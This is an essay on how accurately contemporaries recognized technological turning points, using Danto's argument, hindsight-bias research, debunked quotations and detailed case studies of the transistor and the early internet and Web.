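# How accurately contemporaries recognized pivotal technological moments while they were happening

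## What counts as recognizing a turning point in time

A pivotal technological moment is an invention, discovery or demonstration that goes on to change how large numbers of people live and work. Historians and practitioners settle on a list of such moments well after the fact, and it usually includes the transistor, the early internet, recombinant DNA and the 2012 breakthrough in deep learning. Contemporaries are the experts, journalists, firms, investors and officials who judged an event before anyone knew its consequences. We can compare the letters, news stories, budgets and laws they left with the later consensus, which is the judgment most historians and practitioners now share about how much the event mattered and why. The comparison matters in practice because a government that plans to respond to a dangerous technology once it arrives is assuming that somebody will notice.

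Recognition is a judgment, recorded at the time, that an event is important. The judgment may be right about some aspects of the event and wrong about others. Some argue credibly that nobody can properly make such a judgment.

### Danto's argument

The American philosopher Arthur Danto's 1962 argument starts from what he called narrative sentences, which historians use to write about the past. Danto defined a narrative sentence as one that refers to at least two events separated in time and describes the earlier one (Roth 2012, *The Pasts*). Two examples are "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" and "Aristarchus, in 270 BC, anticipated the theory Copernicus published in 1543." Nobody could have asserted either sentence at the time of the event it describes.

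Danto's ideal chronicler learns of everything the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down at once, but knows nothing of the future. The chronicler's entry for 1618 has every detail of the Defenestration of Prague but leaves out the thirty years of war it set off, which are the main reason anyone now cares about it. Likewise, the entry for Isaac Newton's birth leaves out his later work. An event's significance lies largely in what came of it, and only narrative sentences, which describe an event in terms of later ones, can state that. The chronicler cannot write such sentences, so no amount of information about the present would let anyone state the significance of a present event. The philosopher Louis Mink, quoted in van den Akker's *Knowledge and Narrative*, made the same point when he wrote that only in retrospective stories are "battles decisive, and ideas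 seminal". "The first transistor opened the age of the microchip" is a narrative sentence, so the chronicler could not have written it in 1947.

Northcott (2026), in *What did Danto show?*, distinguishes two reasons why the chronicler fails. Sometimes the future is still open. When a biological population splits, there is not yet a fact about whether a new species has begun, because that depends on what happens over many later generations. In other cases the facts are all present, but the observer lacks the concept needed to recognize them. In 1831 Charles Darwin and Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and failed to notice the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left around them. Astronomical photographs captured black holes before anyone had the idea of one. With new technologies, the missing concept probably hinders recognition as much as the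 open future does, since forecasters can hardly predict a use that has no word yet.

Northcott thinks Danto's argument has negligible practical importance, because everyone already knows that some explanations must wait and that later concepts may overturn present ones, and nobody stops investigating because of it. The argument also doesn't show that contemporaries are bad at recognizing turning points, because it concerns what someone can know and explain. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) points out that a journalist who calls an event historic is in effect predicting what future historians will say. People can predict an open future better than chance, as weather forecasters do daily. Danto's argument therefore rules out certainty, but it doesn't settle how often contemporaries guess right.

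Contrary to Danto, contemporaries do sometimes guess right. Risi and Sharma mention special relativity, the moon landing, the fall of the Berlin Wall and the double-helix structure of DNA as events that people hailed at once and still regard as historic. Even the storming of the Bastille, whose full meaning took years to develop, was seen within days as a legitimate act of popular revolution. Risi and Sharma cite no evidence for their list, and special relativity may not have been hailed so quickly. Still, the moon landing alone is enough to refute the claim that contemporaries never succeed.

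The moon landing is an unusual example, though, because it completed a project with a publicly declared goal. Most of what made it famous had already happened when the astronauts stepped out, whereas a new device more often matters for what it leads to. Someone who called the landing historic in 1969 because lunar colonies would soon follow was right about its fame but wrong about what would follow, and it is unclear whether that should count as recognition.

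### Six questions

A single yes or no is too coarse for such cases, so it is better to ask six separate questions about the record of any event.

1. Who noticed? A few dozen specialists may see something that newspapers and ministries do not. The inventors' own enthusiasm is weak evidence, since inventors praise most of what they make.
2. How large did they think it was? "Important" can mean a better component, a new industry or a change in civilization.
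3. What use did they expect? People may grasp that a device matters and be quite wrong about what for.
4. How soon did they expect it? An investor who is right about the effect but twenty years early can lose everything all the same.
5. What harm did they fear? They may have worried about a danger that never came and overlooked one that did.
6. What did they do about it, with money or policy? Praise is cheap. A budget line, a new law or a halt to research costs somebody something, and so usually says more about belief than a headline does, although firms also spend small sums on things they doubt, as a hedge.

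Danto's argument applies more to some of these than to others. How much an invention matters and what it is used for depend heavily on later events, so a contemporary could only guess at them. But a chronicler could have recorded on the day who noticed the invention and who spent what on it, because these are facts about the time itself.

### Counting hits and errors

To measure how well contemporaries recognize pivotal events in general, one has to count two kinds of error across many cases, since single cases cannot show this. A miss is an event that proved pivotal but that contemporaries did not judge to be so, and a false alarm is an event they judged pivotal that turned out not to be.

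In a hypothetical year, inventors announce 1,000 new devices and processes. Newspapers at the time call 50 of them important, and 10 of the 1,000 eventually prove pivotal.

| | Proved pivotal | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers called it important | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| Newspapers did not | 4 | 946 | 950 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of events called important that turned out to be important, here 6 of 50, or 12%. Recall is the share of important events that people called important at the time, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The base rate is the share of all events judged that turned out to be important, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Plain accuracy is misleading when important events are this rare. The newspapers judged 952 of the 1,000 events correctly, but someone who dismissed every event would have judged 990 correctly while missing all 10 important ones.

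The base rate does a great deal of quiet work. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of unimportant inventions that the newspapers wrongly praise (44 of 990, about 4.4%). Then

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* at 1% this gives the 12% above. Now suppose inventors announce 10,000 things in the year, including the same 10 pivotal ones, and the newspapers are exactly as discerning as before. Recall stays at 60%, but false alarms rise from 44 to 444 and precision falls to about 1.3%, only because there are more unimportant announcements. A low rate of correct "historic breakthrough" headlines is therefore compatible with real skill in the people who write them, and one needs to know the base rate before concluding that their judgment is poor.

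Filling in such a table for real events is hard. Risi and Sharma describe the ideal as a complete census of events, including trivial ones, with each event clearly separable from the rest. Trained experts would score each event's importance at the time, and another team would score it again by the same rules decades or a century later. This would take at least decades, and Risi and Sharma try to approximate it in their own study of diplomatic cables. Most discussion of the subject relies on much poorer evidence, which is misleading in some fairly well understood ways.

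### What people remember having expected

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Fischhoff reported the classic experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Israeli university students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, for instance the war that broke out in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the war ended. Each of these groups was given a different ending, so three of the four were misinformed.

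Students who had not read an ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. Reading that the Gurkhas won raised the Gurkhas' chances from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and six runs of the experiment. In every one, people who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than those who had read no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The less likely an outcome had seemed without the report, the more the report raised estimates of it. This is a problem for the history of technology, where the interesting outcomes often looked unlikely beforehand.

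Telling people about the problem hardly helped. In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered, and those who had read an ending overshot by 8.7 points. Fischhoff also describes a study with Ruth Beyth in which people estimated the likelihood of various results on the eve of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Asked weeks or months later to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened, and lower ones to things they believed had not.

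FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists three replication attempts with mixed results. Chen and colleagues reproduced the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not find the effect. The success of the large 2021 study is a good reason to keep believing in the bias, though perhaps not in the exact size of the 1975 figures.

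Because of hindsight bias, participants who write memoirs will tend to remember having seen the turning point coming, and later readers, who find the outcome obvious, will tend to think everyone else should have seen it too. Relying on documents dated before the outcome avoids the problem with memoirs, but it does not fully protect the reader, because knowing the ending also changes which details seem to matter. Fischhoff's students rated the relevance of each sentence in the passage on a seven-point scale. The remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses averaged 5.78 among those who had read of a British victory and 4.11 among those who had read of a Gurkha one. Similarly, someone reading an old news story that contains a dozen predictions will be drawn to the one that came true or the one that failed most comically.

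### Foolish predictions that nobody made

Much of the literature on comically wrong predictions about technology is unreliable. Perhaps the best-known example is "Everything that can be invented has been invented", which Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, supposedly said in 1899. *A Patently False Patent Myth* (Sass, 1989) recounts the search for its source by Samuel Sass, a retired General Electric librarian. The engineering company TRW had printed the line in magazine advertisements in 1985. Asked where it came from, TRW pointed to two books. *The Experts Speak* (1984) cited *Facts and Fallacies* (1981), which gave no source. In his actual report for 1899, Duell asked Congress for help in improving the patent system and showed the yearly number of patents rising from 435 in 1837 to 25,527. An earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, did write in 1843 that progress "seems to presage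 the arrival of that period when human improvement must end", but this was a rhetorical flourish, and he went on in the same report to list fields where he expected more patents.

The wording may come from a joke. Popik, in *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, found it in the comic *Punch's Almanack* for 1899, where an office boy at a publisher's tells a visiting genius that there is no need for a clerk to examine patents. By 1976 an American newspaper column had claimed that the head of the Patent Office said it to President McKinley. Popik also repeats, from Wikipedia, a glowing forecast of twentieth-century invention that Duell is said to have made in 1902, which needs checking just as much.

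Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly said in 1943, "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers". This quotation has a similar history. The earliest record that Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, could offer on behalf of the *Yale Book of Quotations* is the same 1981 book, *Facts and Fallacies*. IBM says someone garbled a remark that Thomas Watson Jr. made to stockholders in April 1953 about a single model, the IBM 701. The company had taken its plans for the machine to some 20 firms, expecting five orders, and received 18. IBM did underestimate demand, but only on one sales trip, and Watson was reporting that orders had exceeded expectations. Kevin Maney, who wrote a book about Watson, checked about half a dozen of the industry's favourite quotations of this kind and found that one was legitimate, according to Bott (2005) in *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes*.

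Even if every line in these books were authentic, they would be poor evidence, because an editor includes a prediction only if it failed. In terms of the table above, the editor has picked the four misses and the most embarrassing of the 44 false alarms, and left out the six successes and the 946 inventions that people sensibly ignored, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the selection.

### Cases chosen because they mattered

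Serious case studies also have a selection problem, which better documents do not remove. A historian who asks how people received the transistor has chosen it because it proved pivotal. In the invented example, this amounts to reading the files on only the ten pivotal inventions. The historian would find that the newspapers noticed six and missed four, which is a fair estimate of recall, but would not see the 44 false alarms. A commentator who had called all 1,000 inventions pivotal would score ten out of ten on this test.

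Studies of pivotal cases can therefore reveal misses but not false alarms. They remain the best way to learn whether people misjudged a technology's use, timing or harm, since that takes close reading. But measuring precision, the share of announced turning points that proved real, requires samples drawn without regard to outcome, or at least a deliberate search for announced revolutions that never happened.

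Later writers also choose which moment counts as the turning point. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Northcott quotes, wrote of biologists "retrospectively crowning an event" when they name the split that began a species, and historians choose dates in much the same way. If the quarrel in Prague had died down within the year, 1618 would not be a famous date. Risi and Sharma note that the two world wars can be treated as separate or as parts of a single longer conflict, and historians rarely agree on such boundaries. A technology's turning point could be, among other things, the first working model, the public announcement, the first product or the year it became cheap, and these can be decades apart. If later writers choose the first working model, contemporaries will look slow, because there was little to see that day beyond a device on a bench. It is fairer to examine what people wrote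 and spent over a period of years and note when their judgment changed. An official who recognizes a technology's importance after five years may still be in time to regulate it, even if the best investments have gone.

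## The transistor, 1947 to 1956

A transistor is a small piece of solid material in which a weak electrical signal controls a stronger one. Engineers use it as a switch and to amplify signals, such as a voice on a telephone line. Before the transistor, engineers relied mostly on vacuum tubes, glass bulbs in which a hot filament gives off electrons. Tubes were bulky and fragile, used a lot of power and took time to warm up. The transistor became important because manufacturers learned to make transistors microscopic and put enormous numbers of them on one chip. Each laptop and phone now holds billions, as the historian Benjamin Gross notes in Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor* (2022).

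### Inside Bell Labs

Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, had wanted a device like the transistor for years. Its research director, Mervin Kelly, started a group on the physics of solids in 1936. The historian Sheldon Hochheiser writes in IEEE-USA InSight that Kelly hoped to replace the tubes that amplified telephone calls and the millions of relays that switched them. On 16 December 1947 two of the laboratory's physicists, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, amplified a signal with a slab of germanium. A week later they let executives hear speech through it on headphones.

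The company acted as though the discovery was valuable. *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) recounts that it kept the discovery secret for six months while its lawyers drafted patent applications. The inventors were nervous about a rival group at Purdue University. At a physics meeting in January 1948, Seymour Benzer of Purdue told Brattain that somebody ought to put a second metal point on the germanium close to the first, which is nearly a description of the transistor. Brattain later recalled agreeing that it might be a very good experiment and walking away.

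On 23 June 1948 Ralph Bown, who ran research at Bell Labs, showed the transistor to a group of military officers and told them that the press would see it the following week. He deliberately did not ask for permission, because Bell Labs did not want to make it easy for the officers to classify the work. Some of them thought it should stay secret at least until people understood what it could do, but none of the services objected, according to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999). They may have thought the device unimportant, or simply failed to agree on anything within a week. By 1952 officials were more careful, and initially classified the proceedings of a Bell Labs symposium on manufacturing transistors.

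### The announcement and its audiences

At the press conference in New York on 30 June 1948, Bown stood beside a giant model and told reporters that the transistor could "do just about everything a vacuum tube can do" and some things a tube could not. They heard his voice through transistors, a tone that started without any warm-up, and a radio with transistors in place of its tubes. A spokesman said the device "may have far-reaching significance in electronics and electrical communication" (quoted in Laws, *The Surface State Job*, 2022). But according to PBS's *The Big Announcement* (1999), the presentation was long and technical, and Bell Labs told reporters little about future uses beyond replacing tubes.

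*The New York Times* reported the transistor the next day on page 46, at the end of a column called "The News of Radio". The item's first sentence, which the IT History Society reproduces, mentions "several applications in radio where a vacuum tube ordinarily is employed". Associated Press' *It's Been 40 Years Since the Age of Transistors Was Quietly Launched* (1987) gives the item's length as four and a half inches. On the same day the *Madison Eagle*, a New Jersey paper published near the laboratory, reported on its front page that a local man's invention "Could Revolutionize Radio". The other front-page stories, listed in RF Cafe's *1st Newspaper Appearance of Transistor Invention Announcement*, included a lawyer's $50 zoning fine, so the placement was probably due more to local pride than to foresight.

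Later in July, Time's short, accurate article *Little Brain Cell* predicted that the transistor would first be used to amplify currents in telephone circuits. It did not say whether the invention was historic. According to a recollection in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The First Introductory Report of Tansistor*, Torao Ichinomiya, an engineer in Tokyo, bought the magazine at the station and went to work excited the next morning. Hindsight may have exaggerated his excitement, but an engineer who already knew what was wrong with tubes could plausibly have recognized the transistor's importance after two minutes' reading.

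The technical and hobby magazines gave the device more room:

- *Physics Today* ran *New Amplifier* in August, in which the writer thought it "suited for a variety of practical applications".
- *Electronics*, a leading trade journal, put the inventors on its September cover. Two writers who signed with their initials declared in *The Transistor* (1948) that the device was "destined to have far-reaching effects on the technology of electronics".
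- *Popular Science* told its readers that month that it "may start a revolution in electronics", in a passage that KB6NU (2010) quotes.
- In October the amateur radio magazine behind QST's *The "Transistor* (1948) saw little use for it in its readers' own hobby but called it "well worth keeping an eye on".
- The British article Wireless World's *Amplifying Crystal* (1948) forecast many applications, provided that engineers could design suitable circuits and that the noise was tolerable.

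Expertise made these writers more specific, but not always more excited. A magazine for the general public used the boldest phrase, while some of the least enthusiastic judgments came from people who understood amplifiers.

### Which uses they expected

Nearly everyone expected the transistor to take over work that tubes already did. Electronics recommended it for hearing aids and small radios, where batteries were the main nuisance. The magazine also gave "large-scale computers" as an extreme example of equipment that needs many amplifiers. It reasoned that engineers could pack many transistors into a small space without overheating, because transistors have no heater. QST likewise expected the greatest near-term use to be in telephone amplifiers and large computers.

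At least two magazines suggested using transistors in computers within four months of the announcement, but as a way to make the few room-sized machines that then existed cooler and smaller. The archaeologist Michael Schiffer is right to say, in *The Portable Radio in American Life* (1991), that nobody at the time foresaw the information revolution that transistors in computers would bring about.

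Expectations for computers grew over the next few years. Time's *The Versatile Midgets*, published about three and a half years after the invention, called computers "perhaps the most exciting possibility" and imagined a machine that could outcalculate "a regiment of Einsteins". Ryan's *Stereatronics* (1954), published in a mass-market magazine, predicted that computers that filled whole buildings would shrink to the size of a couple of filing cabinets and might run entire factories. These writers still pictured the transistor as a separate part to be wired into a circuit. They did not have the idea of the integrated circuit, in which many transistors are made together on one piece of material, so they could not have foreseen how cheap computing would become.

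Even people in the industry recalled modest expectations. Ian Ross, who worked on transistors in the early 1950s and later became president of Bell Labs, told the Associated Press in 1987 that the pioneers had at first seen the transistor as "a better replacement for the relay and the vacuum tube." Hindsight bias tends to make people overestimate how much they foresaw, so his account is more credible than a claim of foresight would be. It also fits an advertisement (Bell Labs, 1952) that listed amplifying, telephone switching and counting electrical pulses among the likely uses.

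### Good reasons for doubt

Many contemporaries had doubts about the first transistor, and most of them were correct. In the version that reporters saw, two fine wires touched a block of germanium at points about two-thousandths of an inch apart. Current from the first wire released "holes", places where an electron is missing. The holes moved along the surface to the second wire and changed the current there by a similar amount. The output circuit had about 100 times the resistance of the input circuit, so a similar change in current carried about 100 times the power.

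A tube has a high input resistance and a low output resistance, the reverse of the transistor, so engineers could not simply replace tubes with transistors and had to design new circuits. The transistor was also noisier than a tube. It could deliver only about 25 milliwatts, and it worked poorly above about 10 megacycles, too low for much of the radio spectrum. *Electronics* listed all of these limits. *New Amplifier* added that Bell Labs had not begun even pilot production and so could not estimate the cost.

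Transistors turned out to be harder to manufacture than to invent. Workers on the early production lines often threw out four or five transistors for every good one, and Schiffer puts the average price in late 1953 at around $8, when an ordinary radio tube cost less than $1. Some enthusiasts badly misjudged the cost. *Tiny Tremendous Transistors*, published in Boys' Life in October 1952, said that transistors cost only a small fraction of what tubes cost to make.

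The radio industry had also heard similar promises before. In 1946 the electronics company Raytheon claimed that all progressive manufacturers saw "tremendous possibilities" in pocket radios built with its new miniature tubes. The best-known model, the Belmont Boulevard, drained its batteries so quickly that a listener might have had to change them during a baseball game, and it sold poorly. That failure gave radio executives a sensible reason to be wary of the transistor in 1948.

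The device shown in 1948 was Bardeen and Brattain's point-contact transistor, which, according to Riordan and Hoddeson, had almost no commercial impact over the following decade. The industry grew instead out of the junction transistor, which was made of semiconductor layers and had no delicate wires pressing on its surface. William Shockley, who led Bardeen and Brattain's research group, conceived it in January 1948, but Bell Labs did not announce a working one until July 1951.

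### From licences to the Nobel Prize

Coverage became much bolder after the 1951 announcement. Scientific American published *A Revolution in Electronics* that August. In April 1952 Oliver Reed, a trade magazine editor, wrote that the junction transistor "may well revolutionize the entire electronics industry" and would completely replace tubes in equipment such as computers. He was right about the revolution but underestimated its extent, since he also thought it "highly improbable that the transistor will eventually replace the vacuum tube" (Reed, 1952, *The Amazing Transistor*).

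AT&T licensed the transistor to other firms for a $25,000 advance against royalties, and Bell Labs held symposia in September 1951 and April 1952 to teach them what it knew. *Transistors Making Transition From Lab to Commercial Use* (Oliver, 1953), an article in a Salem, Oregon, newspaper, reported that 38 other companies had licences by March 1953. It opened with "A revolution called the transistor" and listed uses in hearing aids, portable radios, wristwatch radios, televisions and much smaller computers. It also reported warnings from more cautious people in the industry that nobody had yet solved mass production. *A Technological Appendix* (2023), a post on a history blog, mentions a *Fortune* article from about the same time on "the year of the transistor".

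The first buyers were those most hampered by the faults of vacuum tubes. The armed services took much of the early output because they would pay a lot to save weight. Hearing-aid makers followed in 1952, because a transistor model cost less than a tenth as much to run as a tube model. The first transistor radio, the Regency TR-1, went on sale in late 1954 for $49.95. *Consumer Reports* reasonably found its music "quite unsatisfactory" and advised readers to wait for something better. But Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, bought several hundred and gave them to engineers who were reluctant to abandon tubes. He eventually ordered IBM to build no more tube computers after June 1958.

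By 1956 transistors had barely begun to replace tubes. According to Radio & Television News' *Transistor Industry* (1956), manufacturers sold just over a million transistors in 1954 and just over three million in 1955, compared with about 250 million tubes a year for new entertainment equipment alone. The 1955 figure amounts to about one transistor for every 80 of those tubes. Bardeen, Brattain and Shockley nevertheless received the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for their research on semiconductors and the discovery of the transistor effect. The prize was for the science, so it does not show that the committee foresaw the industry's growth.

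### Did the press miss it?

The general press was slow to give the transistor much space, perhaps by three to five years, and for most of that time there was no transistor product for readers to buy. The *Times* ran only a short item, which underrated the transistor even compared with what Bell Labs said on the day of the announcement. But that was one paper's decision, and *Popular Science* raised the possibility of a revolution the same summer. Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Cold Reaction by Newspapers toward Big Invention* is typical of later accounts that say journalists ignored the invention, most of which use the *Times* item as their main evidence.

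It is also unfair to judge the *Times* as though its reporter had seen a junction transistor. That better device came out of the same research, so anyone who grasped that solid materials could amplify at all had good reason to be excited. The reporter had much less reason, having seen only a noisy, weak amplifier of unknown price.

The surviving articles are not enough to judge how perceptive the press was overall, since museums and radio hobbyists preserved them because the transistor succeeded. Nobody seems to have counted the newspapers that printed nothing, or the other gadgets that *Popular Science* said that year might start a revolution.

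### The six questions

1. **Who noticed?** Bell Labs' managers did at once, and many engineers and physicists did within about three months. General newspapers and magazines varied widely in 1948 but were mostly enthusiastic by 1953.
2. **How large did they think it was?** Most optimists predicted a revolution in electronics, which was correct but too small. As late as 1961, Wireless World (1961) ranked the transistor as "probably one of the half-dozen most significant radio devices of the half-century."
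3. **What use did they expect?** They were right about telephones, hearing aids and portable radios. Some named computers early on, but they expected better versions of the existing giants.
4. **How soon?** Forecasters erred in both directions. Ed Tudor, whose firm made the TR-1, aimed to sell 20 million in three years and sold about 100,000 in the first. In September 1954 Ryan told readers that they would have to wait some years for a pocket transistor radio, and Tudor's company announced one about six weeks later.
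5. **What harm did they fear?** They feared very little, apart from the officers' worry about giving away a military advantage. Ryan quoted a Westinghouse scientist on how one computer could do the work of 100 machine operators, and presented this as good news.
6. **What did they do about it?** AT&T built a factory, dozens of firms paid for licences, and during the 1950s the American military put more than $50 million into direct subsidies for transistor makers. A $25,000 licence was a cheap hedge for a large company, so the military money is the stronger evidence of belief.

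## The internet, 1969 to 2000

The internet is a worldwide network of computer networks that exchange data by shared rules. It grew out of the ARPANET, which the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) built to link research computers. Most people first used it through the World Wide Web, a system of linked pages that runs on it. Several moments could count as turning points. Two computers exchanged the first ARPANET message in October 1969, the ARPANET adopted the internet's present rules in 1983, Tim Berners-Lee released the Web in 1991, and commercial use took off in 1995. Contemporaries judged the importance of some of these moments much more accurately than others, and specialists were not always the most accurate.

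### The announcement of 1969

On 3 July 1969, two months before the first piece of equipment arrived, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) announced that it would become the first station in a nationwide computer network. This Day in Tech History's *World, Meet the Internet* reproduces the full announcement. UCLA called the network "a major forward step in computer technology" that "may serve as the forerunner of large computer networks of the future". Leonard Kleinrock, the engineering professor in charge of UCLA's part, gave the example of programmers sending a blurred photograph to a distant computer that specialized in graphics. That computer might use a third one before sending back a sharper picture. Kleinrock also forecast that "computer utilities" would probably spread and serve homes and offices across the country, as electric and telephone companies did.

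Kleinrock (2019) writes that this forecast anticipated Web-based services, an always-on connection and access from anywhere, but that is a generous reading. In the 1960s a "computer utility" usually meant a company that would rent out time on large central machines, and a person could expect such companies without expecting the public to publish, shop or argue over the network. He was right that computing would reach homes, which was a bold prediction in 1969, but he concedes that he did not foresee social networking. His example involved machines sharing programs and processing power, whereas email, which an engineer added to the ARPANET in 1971, soon became one of the network's main uses.

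Hardly anyone reported the announcement. Gizmodo's *The Internet's Save-the-Date* reprints a short item from UCLA's student newspaper of 15 July, headlined "Country's computers linked here first". The newspaper cut the forecast about computer utilities and the start of Kleinrock's example, so he refers to "the photo" when no photo has been mentioned. It also gave the number of research centres as "about 5", where the announcement had said about 15.

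On 29 October a UCLA student tried to log in to a computer at the Stanford Research Institute, and the system crashed after two letters. No reporters were there. Kleinrock told the University of California (2019) that his team knew the technology was important and expected it to help "a segment of the population", but "had no idea how truly momentous an event it was". He had earlier told the Daily Bruin (1999) that he suspected the network would become an important resource but never expected it to grow as it did. These admissions are more credible than his reading of the 1969 forecast, given hindsight bias.

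Linking computers to share research sounded "wacky" to many of the scientists who would use the network, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Their objections were mostly practical. When Kleinrock asked the first sites how much outside traffic they would accept, many refused to take any because local users already kept their machines fully busy. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the project at ARPA, recalled in 1989 that leading researchers had supported the network in principle but wanted to keep their own computers to themselves. A couple of years after joining, they "started raving" about sharing research and writing papers together (quoted in ibiblio's *Internet Pioneers*).

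ARPA did not treat the network as a priority either. History of Computer Communications' *Chapter 08* estimates that the network cost about $10 million in its first four years, about 1% of the $833 million ARPA spent in that period. ARPA would probably have spent more on the network if it had expected it to change the world.

### AT&T's refusal

Telephone networks of the time reserved a line for the whole of each call, which wasted 90% or more of the capacity when computers sent data in short bursts, according to Roberts's *The evolution of packet switching* (1978). Packet switching instead cuts each message into small addressed blocks, sends them along shared lines, and reassembles them at the other end. Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain devised it independently in the 1960s, according to *UK role in Packet Switching*.

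By 1971 the ARPANET worked, but ARPA had no legal authority to run a communications network and wanted someone else to take it over. Roberts wrote in the same 1978 article that ARPA asked AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, whether it would take over part of the ARPANET and offer a public service, and that AT&T declined. *What if?* (eagle!wdr, 1981), a post to an online discussion group, quoted Roberts's sentence and mockingly asked for a moment of silence to honour the foresight of AT&T's leaders. Roberts was not a neutral witness, since by 1978 he had spent several years at Telenet, which sold packet-switched services. He also gave no reason in that sentence for AT&T's decision.

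Bob Metcalfe, then a graduate student, showed the network to a dozen AT&T executives at its public demonstration in 1972, hopping between computers in different cities from one terminal. In an oral history quoted by Gruber (2008), he recalled that it crashed and that the executives were laughing when he turned round. But Kleinrock (2025), in *Some random thoughts about ICCC 72*, remembers that the demonstration convinced both the public and many of ARPA's own contractors that packet switching was viable.

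*History of Tier 1 Networks* (Kleinrock, 2026) gives the fullest account of why AT&T rejected packet switching. AT&T argued early on that the method would not work, and that it wanted nothing to do with it even if it did. Kleinrock and his colleagues thought this foolish. He now thinks the decision was a mistake in the long term but made sense in the short term, because a national service might have cost a billion dollars and few customers yet wanted to send data. AT&T planned its own data services in the 1970s and launched one, Net 1000, in 1983. Net 1000 also offered storage and computing to large companies that didn't need them, and AT&T soon closed it at a loss that Kleinrock recalls as around $1 billion.

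Researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs had understood packet switching for years, but the company's managers doubted that there was a business in it. In reply to Kleinrock, Martin (2026) points out in *History of Tier 1 Networks* that Sandy Fraser began work at Bell Labs on a packet network called Spider in the early 1970s. Spider led to Datakit, which AT&T sold in the 1980s and which some customers still used in the early 2010s.

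Unlike AT&T, the British Post Office took an interest in the late 1960s and the French telephone authority in the early 1970s, according to John Day, who was writing in the same email thread as Kleinrock. He thinks the Europeans mainly wanted to protect their monopolies, and that the United States was lucky AT&T stayed out for so long. If Day is right, a powerful company that recognized the internet's importance could have slowed it down.

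Like AT&T, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the firm that built the ARPANET's switching computers, showed little interest at first, partly because it dreaded dealing with federal regulators. It moved only after three employees, frustrated by the delay, left to start a rival company. BBN then recruited Roberts to run its new subsidiary, Telenet. People told him that packet switching would not succeed commercially, according to Computerworld's *Telenet becomes available*. The telephone company GTE bought Telenet in 1979 for about $58 million, and BBN received $13.9 million for the $5.3 million it had invested. Ten years after the ARPANET began, the business AT&T had turned down was still very small for AT&T, which was then taking in more than $58 million every day.

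### The rejected paper of 1991

At the end of the 1980s the internet connected universities and laboratories around the world, but using it usually meant typing commands. Berners-Lee, a British programmer at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, wanted physicists to be able to share documents whatever kind of computer they had. His World Wide Web used hypertext, which is text with links to other documents. Few of his colleagues were interested. In a memoir quoted in MacManus's *1991*, he wrote that people in CERN's computing division "didn't seem to see how it would be useful".

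In December 1991 Berners-Lee and his colleague Robert Cailliau went to Hypertext '91, a research conference in San Antonio, Texas, which had rejected their paper but let them give a demonstration. Noyes (2013) writes that they set up their computer on a table and showed the Web to passing delegates, who were unimpressed because it looked rather simple. The venue had no internet connection, so Berners-Lee could not show the Web's main advantage, that a click could fetch a page from another continent.

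One of the reviewers, Mark Frisse, recommended rejection and was later happy to have been wrong, according to Better Posters' *Posters can change the world*. He explained his reasons in a video. According to a summary of it in a discussion between skry and other social media users, Frisse thought the Web's design would not scale. He also objected that Berners-Lee allowed links to break, which he thought would produce a "spaghetti bowl of gotos", a tangle like a program that jumps around until nobody can follow it. Frisse was recalling these reasons long afterwards, and his original review may have been different.

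The complaint about links was common among specialists. Many wanted each link recorded at both ends, so that the system could repair or remove it when either document moved. On the Web, only the page containing a link records it. An author can therefore link to any page without asking permission, but the link fails if that page disappears. Carpenter (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of the Gopher Protocol*, remembers Berners-Lee arguing about this in public with Hermann Maurer, who had built a rival system. Berners-Lee held that a system with two-way links and constant checking could not come into wide use. The Web's growth suggests that he was right, and that the defect Frisse identified helped it scale.

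Another expert was even more dismissive. Before the conference, Berners-Lee visited the University of North Carolina, where his host, Paul Jones, phoned a computer scientist in a nearby department. Jones's account in ibiblio's *The Story Behind the WWW Hypertext 91 Demo Page* lists the six "deadly problems" he heard in reply. Five were technical. For example, links went only one way, and servers kept no memory of earlier visits. The sixth was that Berners-Lee was giving the Web away, so "it has no value at all". Several of the technical criticisms were accurate, and programmers later had to work around those problems. The sixth was wrong, because a free system could spread without anyone negotiating a licence.

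Jones and Frisse were both looking back. Hardman's *Hypertext '91 Trip Report* (1992) is better evidence because she wrote it two months after the conference, for colleagues in Amsterdam. Her highlight was an electronic information kiosk about San Antonio. She gave the Web one paragraph, in a section on leaflets near the end, and accurately described it as a way to reach many existing data systems through a single interface. She included the inventors' telephone numbers for anyone who wanted to try it.

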